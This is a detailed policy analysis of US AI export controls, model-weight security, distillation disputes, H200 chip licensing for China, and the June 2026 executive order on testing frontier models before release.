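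These companies had sales to lose, but the diplomatic objection was fair. Supporters of the limits could answer that the middle tier included the countries smugglers moved chips through, and that 50,000 H100s was a large allocation for most countries. The later decision to require licenses for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries suggests that the concern about diversion was reasonable, whether or not a worldwide system was a good idea.

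On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a simpler replacement. The public still had two days to comment, and the docket had received 67 comments by mid-May.

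The announcement did not repeal anything, because BIS had to publish a new rule to do that. Until it did, 4E091 stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025 Senator Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, which can reject them by joint resolution.

GAO decided in 2026 that the planned rescission was not yet a final action. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the instruction not to enforce the rule counted as a rule under the act. Pillsbury added that BIS had not submitted the instruction to Congress. The president had in effect suspended a published regulation without the submission that would have given Congress a chance to vote. The president could still have vetoed a resolution rejecting the instruction.

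BIS had planned to finish the formal rescission by the end of September 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier (2026). It finished in November, with the November chip rule, which it filed on November 16 and published on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the deletions, though BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips. As of December 4, 2026, the EAR have no separate classification for model weights, but BIS can still restrict a particular developer by is-informed letter.

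### Who sets weight security now

Developers mostly decide how to protect their own models. They publish frameworks setting out which protections they will adopt as their models become more capable, and they can change those frameworks themselves.

Federal contracts add requirements for companies that sell to the government. A cloud service that handles agency data generally needs FedRAMP authorization, and a company that works with classified information must meet separate rules on facilities and staff. These rules mainly protect the government's data, so a developer can satisfy them for its government service while protecting its other copies of the weights less strictly. Section 1513 of the defense act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, goes further. It requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it buys, covering model weights and the risk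 of theft, and to put it into contracts. The section does not apply to developers who do no defense work.

The NSA and CAISI give advice on protecting model weights, but companies don't have to follow it. In April 2024 the NSA and its partners recommended that organizations keep weights in a separate, tightly restricted part of the network and harden every interface that can reach them. In January 2025 CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, covered theft in its draft guidance on managing the misuse of models. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security and CAISI to work with developers to guard against hackers and insiders, but it doesn't bind companies either.

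The clearest duty on private developers comes from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which since January 1, 2026 has required large frontier developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights against theft. The law does not set a minimum level of security. In Congress, House members proposed in June 2025 that the NSA write a security playbook for developers. That September, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers give the Energy Department their weights for testing if it asks for them.

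#### What it takes to stop a state

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the government, identified 38 ways to steal weights. They proposed a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's people and time | Attacker's budget |
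|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hacker | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Leading state, in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

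One defense at the higher levels is to limit how fast data can leave the network that holds the weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes one terabyte. A thief could copy it in a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but would need about three months at a megabit per second, which gives defenders time to notice. Text takes far less space than weights, so a developer can limit the connection and still answer customers.

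SL5 also requires protection against agents inside the company, tampered hardware, and software flaws that only the attacker knows about. RAND concluded that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had adopted a security standard meant to stop attackers including most criminal groups. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or state programs that specifically target the company, so it was closest to RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended SL2 for models that could significantly help with biological or cyber attacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI described its controls without tying them to RAND's levels.

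In 2025 at least one leading developer said publicly that it was not protected against a determined state, which was the main concern behind 4E091. These assessments also come from the companies themselves. An export license wouldn't have stopped a spy either, but the data-center conditions would have let the government require outside checks, at least for weights and chips abroad.

### Copying a model through its outputs

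A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Developers routinely distill their own models, but American companies object when competitors distill the American companies' models in breach of their terms of service.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the government's response. In April its director, Michael Kratsios, sent federal departments a memorandum saying that foreign entities, mainly in China, were copying American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American AI companies and to explore ways to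 hold the copiers accountable. China rejected the accusation. The same month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill to identify and sanction the copiers.

The White House office can coordinate, but it does not issue licenses or impose sanctions, so any penalty has to come from Commerce, Treasury or another department. The companies supplied much of the public evidence and would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors. It is hard to tell from account records how much the copied answers contributed to a Chinese model, but large numbers of fake accounts are good evidence that someone was trying to get around the rules. Classification 4E091 would not have helped, because it covered weights and not answers.

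### The dispute over open weights

NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications office, recommended in 2024 that the government define which models should be tested before their weights were widely available. The Trump administration has favored open models more strongly. Its AI Action Plan encouraged American companies to publish them, partly so that businesses and researchers abroad would not come to depend on Chinese ones.

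The voluntary review framework under the June 2026 executive order reportedly leaves out open-weight models, though the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration wanted more American alternatives to Chinese models. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that on August 4 officials told Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies that they were considering extending the framework to open models.

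Supporters of open weights argue that outside researchers can examine the models, small companies can use them without paying a large developer, and users can keep their data on their own machines. Critics reply that anyone who has the weights can train away a model's refusals, and that a developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model once people have copied it. They find it odd for the government to review a closed model, which its developer can still correct or shut off, and exempt an equally capable open one. The exemption is easier to defend while open models are clearly weaker than closed ones, or while equally strong Chinese open models are available anyway.

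Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of the weights once they publish them and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. The EAR also generally do not cover published technology and software. Before publication, the government can still control the chips needed for training, or a private transfer of weights to a foreign company. After publication, anyone can download a copy from anyone else, so there is no exporter to license.

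The reply is that these earlier points are weak too. A control on American weights doesn't stop a Chinese company from training and publishing its own model, and a control on chips affects harmless models as well as dangerous ones. To keep a particular American model from becoming public, the government would have to forbid its publication, which would be a much larger step than licensing a sale.

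### Are weights speech?

If weights are speech, requiring permission to publish them is a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it takes place, which American courts rarely allow. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when developers challenged export licenses for encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that licensing encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a larger panel could decide. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech, because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but did not decide whether the export rules were valid.

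The government can answer that programmers can read source code, but nobody reads billions of weights to learn what their author thinks. Training sets the weights, and people use them mainly to run the model. Courts give the government more room to regulate what software does than what it expresses. Developers can reply that weights shape what a model tells its users, and that researchers study and share them to exchange ideas about how models work. The government has the better argument about transferring closed weights to a single foreign buyer, but a harder case against a researcher who wants to publish weights.

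Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that the answer is unclear but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, go to court to keep a ban in place, and prove there that the ban is justified.

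Export licensing meets none of these conditions, since companies cannot enforce its deadlines and would have to bring any constitutional claim themselves. Officials could object that a judge would have only days to assess classified evidence about a model's capabilities, and that if the judge wrongly allowed a release, the weights could not be recalled. But judges already review classified evidence in private in other cases, and a court could keep a short ban in place while it decides. A system with these protections would be slower for the government to use but more likely to survive a lawsuit.

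## Chip sales to China from 2025 to mid-2026: the president decides

When President Trump returned to office in January 2025, Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China without a license, because it had designed the chip to stay below the limits of the 2023 rule. Between April 2025 and January 2026, the government restricted H20 sales, allowed them again, claimed a share of the revenue, and then moved to allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP. BIS published no rule on these sales until January 2026.

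| Date | Decision | Who announced it | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | License requirement for Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 | The companies | Private notice to each company |
| July 2025 | Promise of licenses for both chips | The companies | Private assurance |
| August 2025 | 15% of the revenue for the government | Trump | Unpublished agreement |
| September 2025 | Controls on affiliates of listed companies | BIS | Interim final rule |
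| November 2025 | One-year suspension of the affiliates rule | The White House | Trade deal with China, then a BIS rule |
| December 2025 | H200 sales, with 25% for the government | Trump | Social media post |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 licenses, and a 25% tariff | BIS and Trump | Final rule and presidential proclamation |

### The H20 requirement and its reversal

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to send the H20 to China or another arms-embargoed country, or to any company with its headquarters or parent there, according to a filing by Nvidia (2025). The H20's TPP was too low for the existing rule, so the new requirement applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a processor can read its memory, which often limits how fast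 a trained model can answer users. The H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, although it is much weaker at calculation.

The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Existing rules already restricted chips for Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. A group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* argued that Tencent had very likely broken those rules by installing H20s in a facility that trained a large model. On April 14 the government told Nvidia that the license requirement would last indefinitely, and the company expected to lose $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. AMD's MI308 also needed a license, and AMD warned investors that it might not get one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025).

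Leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had asked the White House in January 2025 to consider restricting the H20. The committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, strongly supported the April decision. Nvidia opposed it, and Huang met Trump in July. Days later Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licenses. The license requirement stayed in place, so officials could reverse the policy by granting licenses, without publishing anything.

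Commerce Secretary Lutnick said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the reversal was part of a trade deal on rare earth magnets, which American manufacturers buy from China. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, also defended the decision. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials worried that the government was trading national security decisions for trade concessions or revenue. Earlier administrations had rejected Chinese attempts to negotiate over export controls.

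Moolenaar objected in a letter to Lutnick, arguing that officials should have compared the H20 with the best chip China could make in large numbers, not with the best American chips. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes his proposal for a limit that would stay just ahead of Chinese production. American companies could then compete with Huawei without selling Chinese customers much that they couldn't buy at home. But officials would have to keep estimating what Chinese factories could produce, and the limit would loosen each time those factories improved.

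### Fifteen percent of the revenue

On August 11, 2025, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from H20 and MI308 sales in China. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had negotiated it down. Commerce had begun issuing H20 licenses a few days earlier. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that officials expected the 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it.

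The Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court has applied this ban strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), it struck down a harbor charge on exports because the charge was based on the cargo's value, not on the port services the exporter used. The government could charge for a service, but 15% of revenue bears no relation to the cost of reviewing a license. ECRA's ban on license fees was a second obstacle.

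The White House press secretary said Commerce was still working out the legality and mechanics of the deal. Trump defended it as a good bargain over an old chip. Government lawyers could argue that the payment was contractual and not a tax, because the companies had agreed to it. That defense is weak if the companies could get licenses only by agreeing. A better defense is that the chips were arguably never "exported from any State", because they were made in Taiwan and Nvidia could ship them directly to China. This would not answer the objection under ECRA, which has no exception for goods made abroad.

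The companies best placed to sue also wanted the licenses, and they would earn more by keeping 85% of the revenue than by making no sales. In its report, the Congressional Research Service suggested that members of Congress might examine what authority the government had to take the proceeds.

### The affiliates rule and the trade truce

Before September 2025, a company on the Entity List could set up a subsidiary under another name that did not automatically face the same restrictions. On September 29 BIS issued an interim final rule, effective that day, that extended the restrictions to any company in which listed parties held at least 50%. BIS counted their shares together, so the rule covered a firm in which one listed company held 30% and another held 25%. The same threshold applied to owners on a separate list of military end users and to some owners under Treasury sanctions.

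The rule closed an obvious gap, but exporters now had to trace the owners of each foreign customer, which can be difficult when the customer is a private Chinese company. China objected strongly and on October 9 announced broad new controls on rare earths. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods.

Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in South Korea on October 30 and agreed to a truce. For a year, China would suspend its new rare earth controls and the United States would suspend the affiliates rule. The American suspension began on November 10, 2025. The White House published the suspension as one of the deal's terms, which makes it the clearest case in this period of an export control given up in a negotiation. The additions to the Entity List had already stopped in October.

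Gregory Meeks later said that Trump had turned export controls into a "bargaining chip", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported from a House hearing. American factories depended on Chinese rare earths and could not quickly replace them, so the administration had a reason to bargain. But under ECRA, the executive is supposed to control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, and BIS had justified the affiliates rule on those grounds only six weeks before suspending it.

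### The H200 decision of December 2025

After the South Korea summit, Trump said he and Xi had discussed China's purchases of American chips, but not Nvidia's most advanced line, Blackwell, according to ABC News. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other advisers had reportedly argued against selling Blackwell chips to China. The H200 was a compromise between those chips and the H20. It belongs to the generation before Blackwell but can still train modern AI models.

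Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes months of debate inside the administration. Officials had seen Chinese companies work harder on their own AI chips since the first controls in 2022, and they seem to have concluded that H200 sales could slow this effort while the United States kept its newer chips out of China. Nvidia had lobbied for the sales for months.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, that the government would receive 25%, and that the same terms would apply to AMD. The same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling H100 and H200 chips to China.

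In a letter to Lutnick, Moolenaar (2025) warned that China might gain millions of chips "generations beyond its domestic capabilities". He asked for a briefing by January 15, 2026, on the evidence and analysis behind the decision, which BIS put into force on that date.

### The rule and the tariff of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The two chips that Trump had promised to allow fall within these limits. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, and AMD's MI325X about 20,900. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, exceeds both limits.

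A seller must meet several conditions to get the easier review. It must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. The Chinese recipient must screen its customers to avoid renting computing power to the Chinese military or to listed companies. The seller must also give BIS the names of the expected remote users.

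BIS also capped exports of each chip model to China at half of what the seller has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, measured in TPP. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to those customers, it could send 500,000 to China. Shipments count from the date the model first went on sale, so a popular older chip has a higher cap than one that has just come out.

BIS made the rule final at once, using ECRA's exemption from public notice and comment. In a BIS press release (2026), Kessler said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Members of both parties had doubts. At a hearing that week, House Foreign Affairs chairman Brian Mast said that China would likely overtake the United States in AI if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026).

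#### How the government collects 25%

The text of the BIS rule does not include the 25% payment, although Eastland and Ford list it among the rule's conditions. Trump imposed the charge separately, as a tariff, in a proclamation of January 14, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He relied on section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president, after an investigation by Commerce, adjust imports that threaten national security. Commerce had sent him its report on December 22, two weeks after he announced the 25% charge.

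The rule and the tariff work together. BIS gives case-by-case review only to chips exported from the United States and still presumes it will deny shipments from anywhere else. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so to get that review the company has to bring them into the United States first. The tariff is due when they enter, and they also go through the laboratory test there. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026), the tariff applies to certain advanced chips that are not intended for use in the United States. Importers can often recover duties on goods they re-export, but they can't recover this one, as Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) explains.

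The tariff is easier to defend than the 15% share. The Constitution allows taxes on imports, and the Supreme Court held in 1976 that section 232 let the president charge fees on imported oil. The importer also owes the tariff at the border whether or not BIS grants a license, so it is not formally a license fee.

The constitutional objection remains. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Supreme Court said that the ban on export taxes covers duties imposed on goods because someone intends to export them. Nvidia owes a 25% duty on an H200 for Alibaba but nothing on an identical chip for a data center in Texas. The government can answer that the duty falls on foreign goods as they arrive, and that exempting domestic users helps build the American AI industry. A challenger would reply that the chips enter the country only because BIS requires it, and that chips on their way to China pose little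 threat to the United States as imports.

### What licensing produced

On July 14, 2026, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status, but did not elaborate. Mast made the figures public on November 19. ECRA protects license information but lets Congress disclose it if withholding it would be "contrary to the national interest", the phrase that Mast's committee used.

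Sellers asked to export 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter. None of the approved chips had shipped by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

| Buyer | Chips approved by May 11, 2026 | Pentagon list of Chinese military companies |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | Since January 2025 |
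| ByteDance | About 150,000 | Not among the listed buyers named in the reports |
| Didi | About 100,000 | Not among the listed buyers named in the reports |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | Since June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | Since June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | Since June 2026 |

The ByteDance and Didi figures come from *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026), which breaks the approvals down by seller. Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and AMD had similar approvals for Didi and for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The repeated figure suggests that officials capped each seller at 75,000 chips per customer, although the January rule contains no such limit. According to Eastland and Ford, BIS approved 75,000 of the about 950,000 chips that Nvidia applied to sell to Alibaba.

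The Pentagon had added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to its list in February 2026 but quickly withdrew that version, so only Tencent was formally on the list when Commerce approved the sales. But Commerce officials already knew that the Pentagon suspected the other three companies.

The smaller companies raise more doubts. Commerce approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble them into servers. *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted by The Business Times, investigated several of them. New Matrix, an assembler in Beijing founded in 2025, gave an address that was an empty shell. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm that Commerce put on the Entity List in 2024. Maginfra, another assembler, had a small locked office with nobody in it. Analysts believed the company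 was an offshoot of Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List, because the two share staff and patents.

Two approved buyers had links to suppliers of the Chinese military. Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology partly operates from a data center owned by Range Intelligent Computing, which provides cloud services for a satellite program run by a provincial defense bureau. Shanghai Jiatang grew out of Datang Telecom, a state-owned chipmaker that supplies the military.

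None of this proves that a chip would have reached the military. Shared staff or a family connection is weaker evidence than ownership, and the affiliates rule would have covered these companies only if listed parties owned at least half of their shares. But the January rule relies heavily on what applicants certify about their customers, and it is hard to see how officials could check the security of a company with no visible staff. Dhar reports in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that every application described the risk of diversion as low.

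One of them was an April 2026 application from Nvidia to sell more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service. That company has ties to Megaspeed, a data-center operator under criminal investigation for possible chip smuggling. Nvidia said it had not shipped an H200 to the company and would not. A Commerce spokesperson told Dhar that several agencies deliberate on each licensing decision. The released figures do not show how closely State, Defense and Energy looked at these buyers.

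#### Beijing holds back purchases

An American license only permits a sale, and the Chinese government had its own approval process. In December 2025, Chinese officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they needed and what for. According to Tom's Hardware, the officials considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese chips. On December 12, days after Trump's announcement, Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

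In the summer of 2025, Beijing had also questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia therefore sold few H20s even after it had licenses, and the 15% share brought the U.S. government little money.

China first allowed H200 purchases in the quarter that ended in July 2026, when they made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. In the next quarter, which ended in October, H200 sales to China reached $2.4 billion, or about 2.2% of data-center revenue. A 25% tariff on that amount would be $600 million. If each chip sold for about $30,000, Nvidia delivered roughly 80,000, a small part of what BIS had approved. In November Nvidia stopped all H200 shipments to China and gave no reason.

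### Dependence or scarcity

Supporters of the sales want Chinese companies to depend on American chips. Developers write much of their AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving it to Huawei's chips takes time and money. Supporters argue that if Chinese developers stay with CUDA, Huawei will have fewer customers and less money to improve its products, while American companies can spend their Chinese revenue on research. The administration adds that China would get only older chips. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports the administration's claim that these chips are generations behind the latest technology.

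Opponents want to keep China short of computing power. They argue that Chinese engineers are already good at designing models and that a shortage of advanced chips holds them back. In a July 2025 letter, Moolenaar wrote that Huawei was expected to supply 200,000 of one of its main AI chips that year, while American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors. The approvals of early 2026 covered more than four times as many chips as Huawei's 200,000, and an H200 is considerably more powerful than the Huawei chip. Huawei's output has probably grown since, so the comparison overstates the gap in 2026, but the approved chips would still have been a large addition to China's supply.

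In a letter described by the Office of Gregory Meeks, Meeks and Warren also argued that H200 licenses conflict with ECRA's policy of restricting exports that would significantly add to another country's "military potential". The administration can point to another part of the same policy statement, which says that national security requires American companies to be competitive in world markets. Congress did not specify which aim takes priority, so in practice the president chooses.

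The effect of selling American chips to China depends largely on whether they replace Chinese chips or add to them. If Huawei has trouble finding customers, each H200 sold in China could take a sale away from it. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, because Chinese factories cannot produce enough, each H200 adds to China's computing power. American controls on chip-making equipment and high-bandwidth memory make the second case more likely, since they limit how many chips Huawei can produce.

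The evidence to late 2026 gives the dependence argument little support. Chinese companies wanted American chips, as Alibaba's share of the applications suggests, but their government would not let them buy freely. Beijing can protect Huawei's market by refusing imports, whatever Washington allows. The Congressional Research Service notes that technological self-reliance was already Chinese policy. Supporters of the argument can reply that the sales were never fairly tested, and that years of American restrictions gave Beijing good reason to distrust American supply.

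Opponents were right that Chinese companies would want far more chips than the administration approved, and the records of New Matrix and Maginfra support their doubts about the screening. Their warning that H200 sales would let China catch up remains untested, because so few chips arrived. Schumer said in September 2026 that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs", but H200s had made up less than 1% of Nvidia's latest reported data-center revenue, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A White House spokesman replied to Schumer that the administration ran the most rigorous export controls in modern history. That claim is hard to reconcile with the suspended affiliates rule and the long pause in Entity List additions.

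Direct sales are also only part of China's chip supply. Many Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to the New York Times investigation, and those chips can be newer than the H200. A Chinese developer that can rent these chips loses less when Beijing blocks an H200 purchase, and Washington gains less by refusing a license.

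## Testing models before release: the executive order of June 2, 2026

No federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a model, so the government's role in releases began with voluntary tests. In August 2024, CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, Commerce announced further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

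CAISI could not delay a release, but in the spring of 2026 a contract dispute and a new model brought in officials with more power.

### The Pentagon dispute and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic wanted its Defense Department contracts to prohibit the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove Anthropic from all military work, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. Early in 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The law behind the designation concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage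 a military system, so using it in a contract dispute with an American company was unusual.

Anthropic sued, and by March 27 a federal judge in California had issued a preliminary injunction against the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticizing it in public. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute, and the litigation was still unresolved in early June. Other parts of the government, including the NSA, kept working with Anthropic during the dispute. Later in June, however, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

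The new model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. It found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers. Such a model can help defenders find and repair flaws, but attackers can also use it to break in. Anthropic at first gave it to only about 50 organizations. The administration wanted more federal agencies to have it to test their own networks.

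Mythos sped up work on AI policy already under way in the White House. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, led the effort. On April 17 she and other officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, even though a federal department had blacklisted the company.

### A 90-day draft and a 30-day order

Officials disagreed about how strictly the government should vet new models. In early May some wanted the government to see new models first but not to have the power to block them, Axios reported. The White House cyber office was working on another plan, for the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Some officials publicly compared the idea to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs. According to Tom's Hardware, an early draft of the order would have made vetting mandatory.

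The draft order that Trump was due to sign on May 21 did not make government review mandatory. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes the draft's text, under which developers "would be able to" give the government access for up to 90 days, although The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the review as mandatory. The draft also had the same clause against licensing as the final order.

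The White House had already invited technology executives to the Oval Office when Trump canceled the signing. David Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, reportedly raised objections with the president personally. Lennett also names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who pressed for a delay, and reports that Sacks called the draft "just something doomers wanted." Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and that he worried about America's lead over China.

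The president signed a revised version of the order in private on June 2. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes from the draft. The maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The revised order also added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted, where the draft had named only the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of Commerce that houses CAISI.

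Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reported that Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because developers could fit the review into their other release preparations. He said government lawyers had told him the 30 days were calendar days. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had won only a delay, since Trump then signed "practically the same document".

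Sacks's relief suggests that companies expected officials to insist on the maximum period in the May draft. Otherwise the maximum would not have mattered, because a developer could already have offered 30 days, or none.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets the rules on releases and gave officials 60 days to complete two tasks. Treasury, the NSA and CISA share responsibility for both and must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and Commerce.

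The first task is to create classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order leaves that decision to the NSA director, who consults others in the Defense Department, the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and CISA, among others. The order does not include Commerce or Treasury in this consultation.

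The order's wording does not make clear whether the NSA director sets the threshold, designates particular models, or does both. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, take it to mean the director decides which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as giving the director both roles, and objects that the official who sets the standard should not also judge whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

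The second task is to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could use it to:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"; and
3. choose those partners together with the government.

The 30 days end when the first outside partners get the model, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to several banks on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government's access could begin on August 2, two months before the public release. If the developer skipped the partner stage, the government's access could begin only 30 days before the public release.

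The order sets no minimum period and does not require the developer to wait for the results. It also has no provision for what happens if the tests show that a model is dangerous. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes that developers be free to release a model when the time runs out, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why in writing. It also proposes that developers be able to appeal. Applicants for export licenses already have some of these protections.

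There are also no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out. A bank or software company with early access can repair its systems before attackers get a similar model, while a competitor left off the list has to wait. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that officials could use the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration.

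Under its final clause, nothing in Section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only that section. The order preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and Commerce used its export powers later in June to restrict two Anthropic models. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue officials merely for ignoring the clause.

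A developer could still challenge a licensing requirement that had no basis in a statute. The legal and policy journal Just Security argues that courts would quickly block such a requirement, because the order cites no statute that would support it and a president cannot impose licensing alone.

### From Commerce to the NSA

Under President Biden's 2023 order and 2024 memorandum, developers dealt mainly with the Commerce Department, while the NSA's job was to test models' cyber capabilities. The June 2026 order gave the NSA director the power to decide which models the government reviews.

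| | Biden's order and memorandum | Order of June 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main contact for developers | AI Safety Institute, in Commerce | No single office |
| How a model qualifies | Published threshold of training compute, for reporting | Classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Who can set or change the threshold | Commerce | NSA director, on the broader reading |
| Risks singled out for classified tests | Cyber (NSA), nuclear and radiological (Energy) | Cyber |
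| Duty to report | Yes | No |
| Duty to submit a model for testing | No | No |

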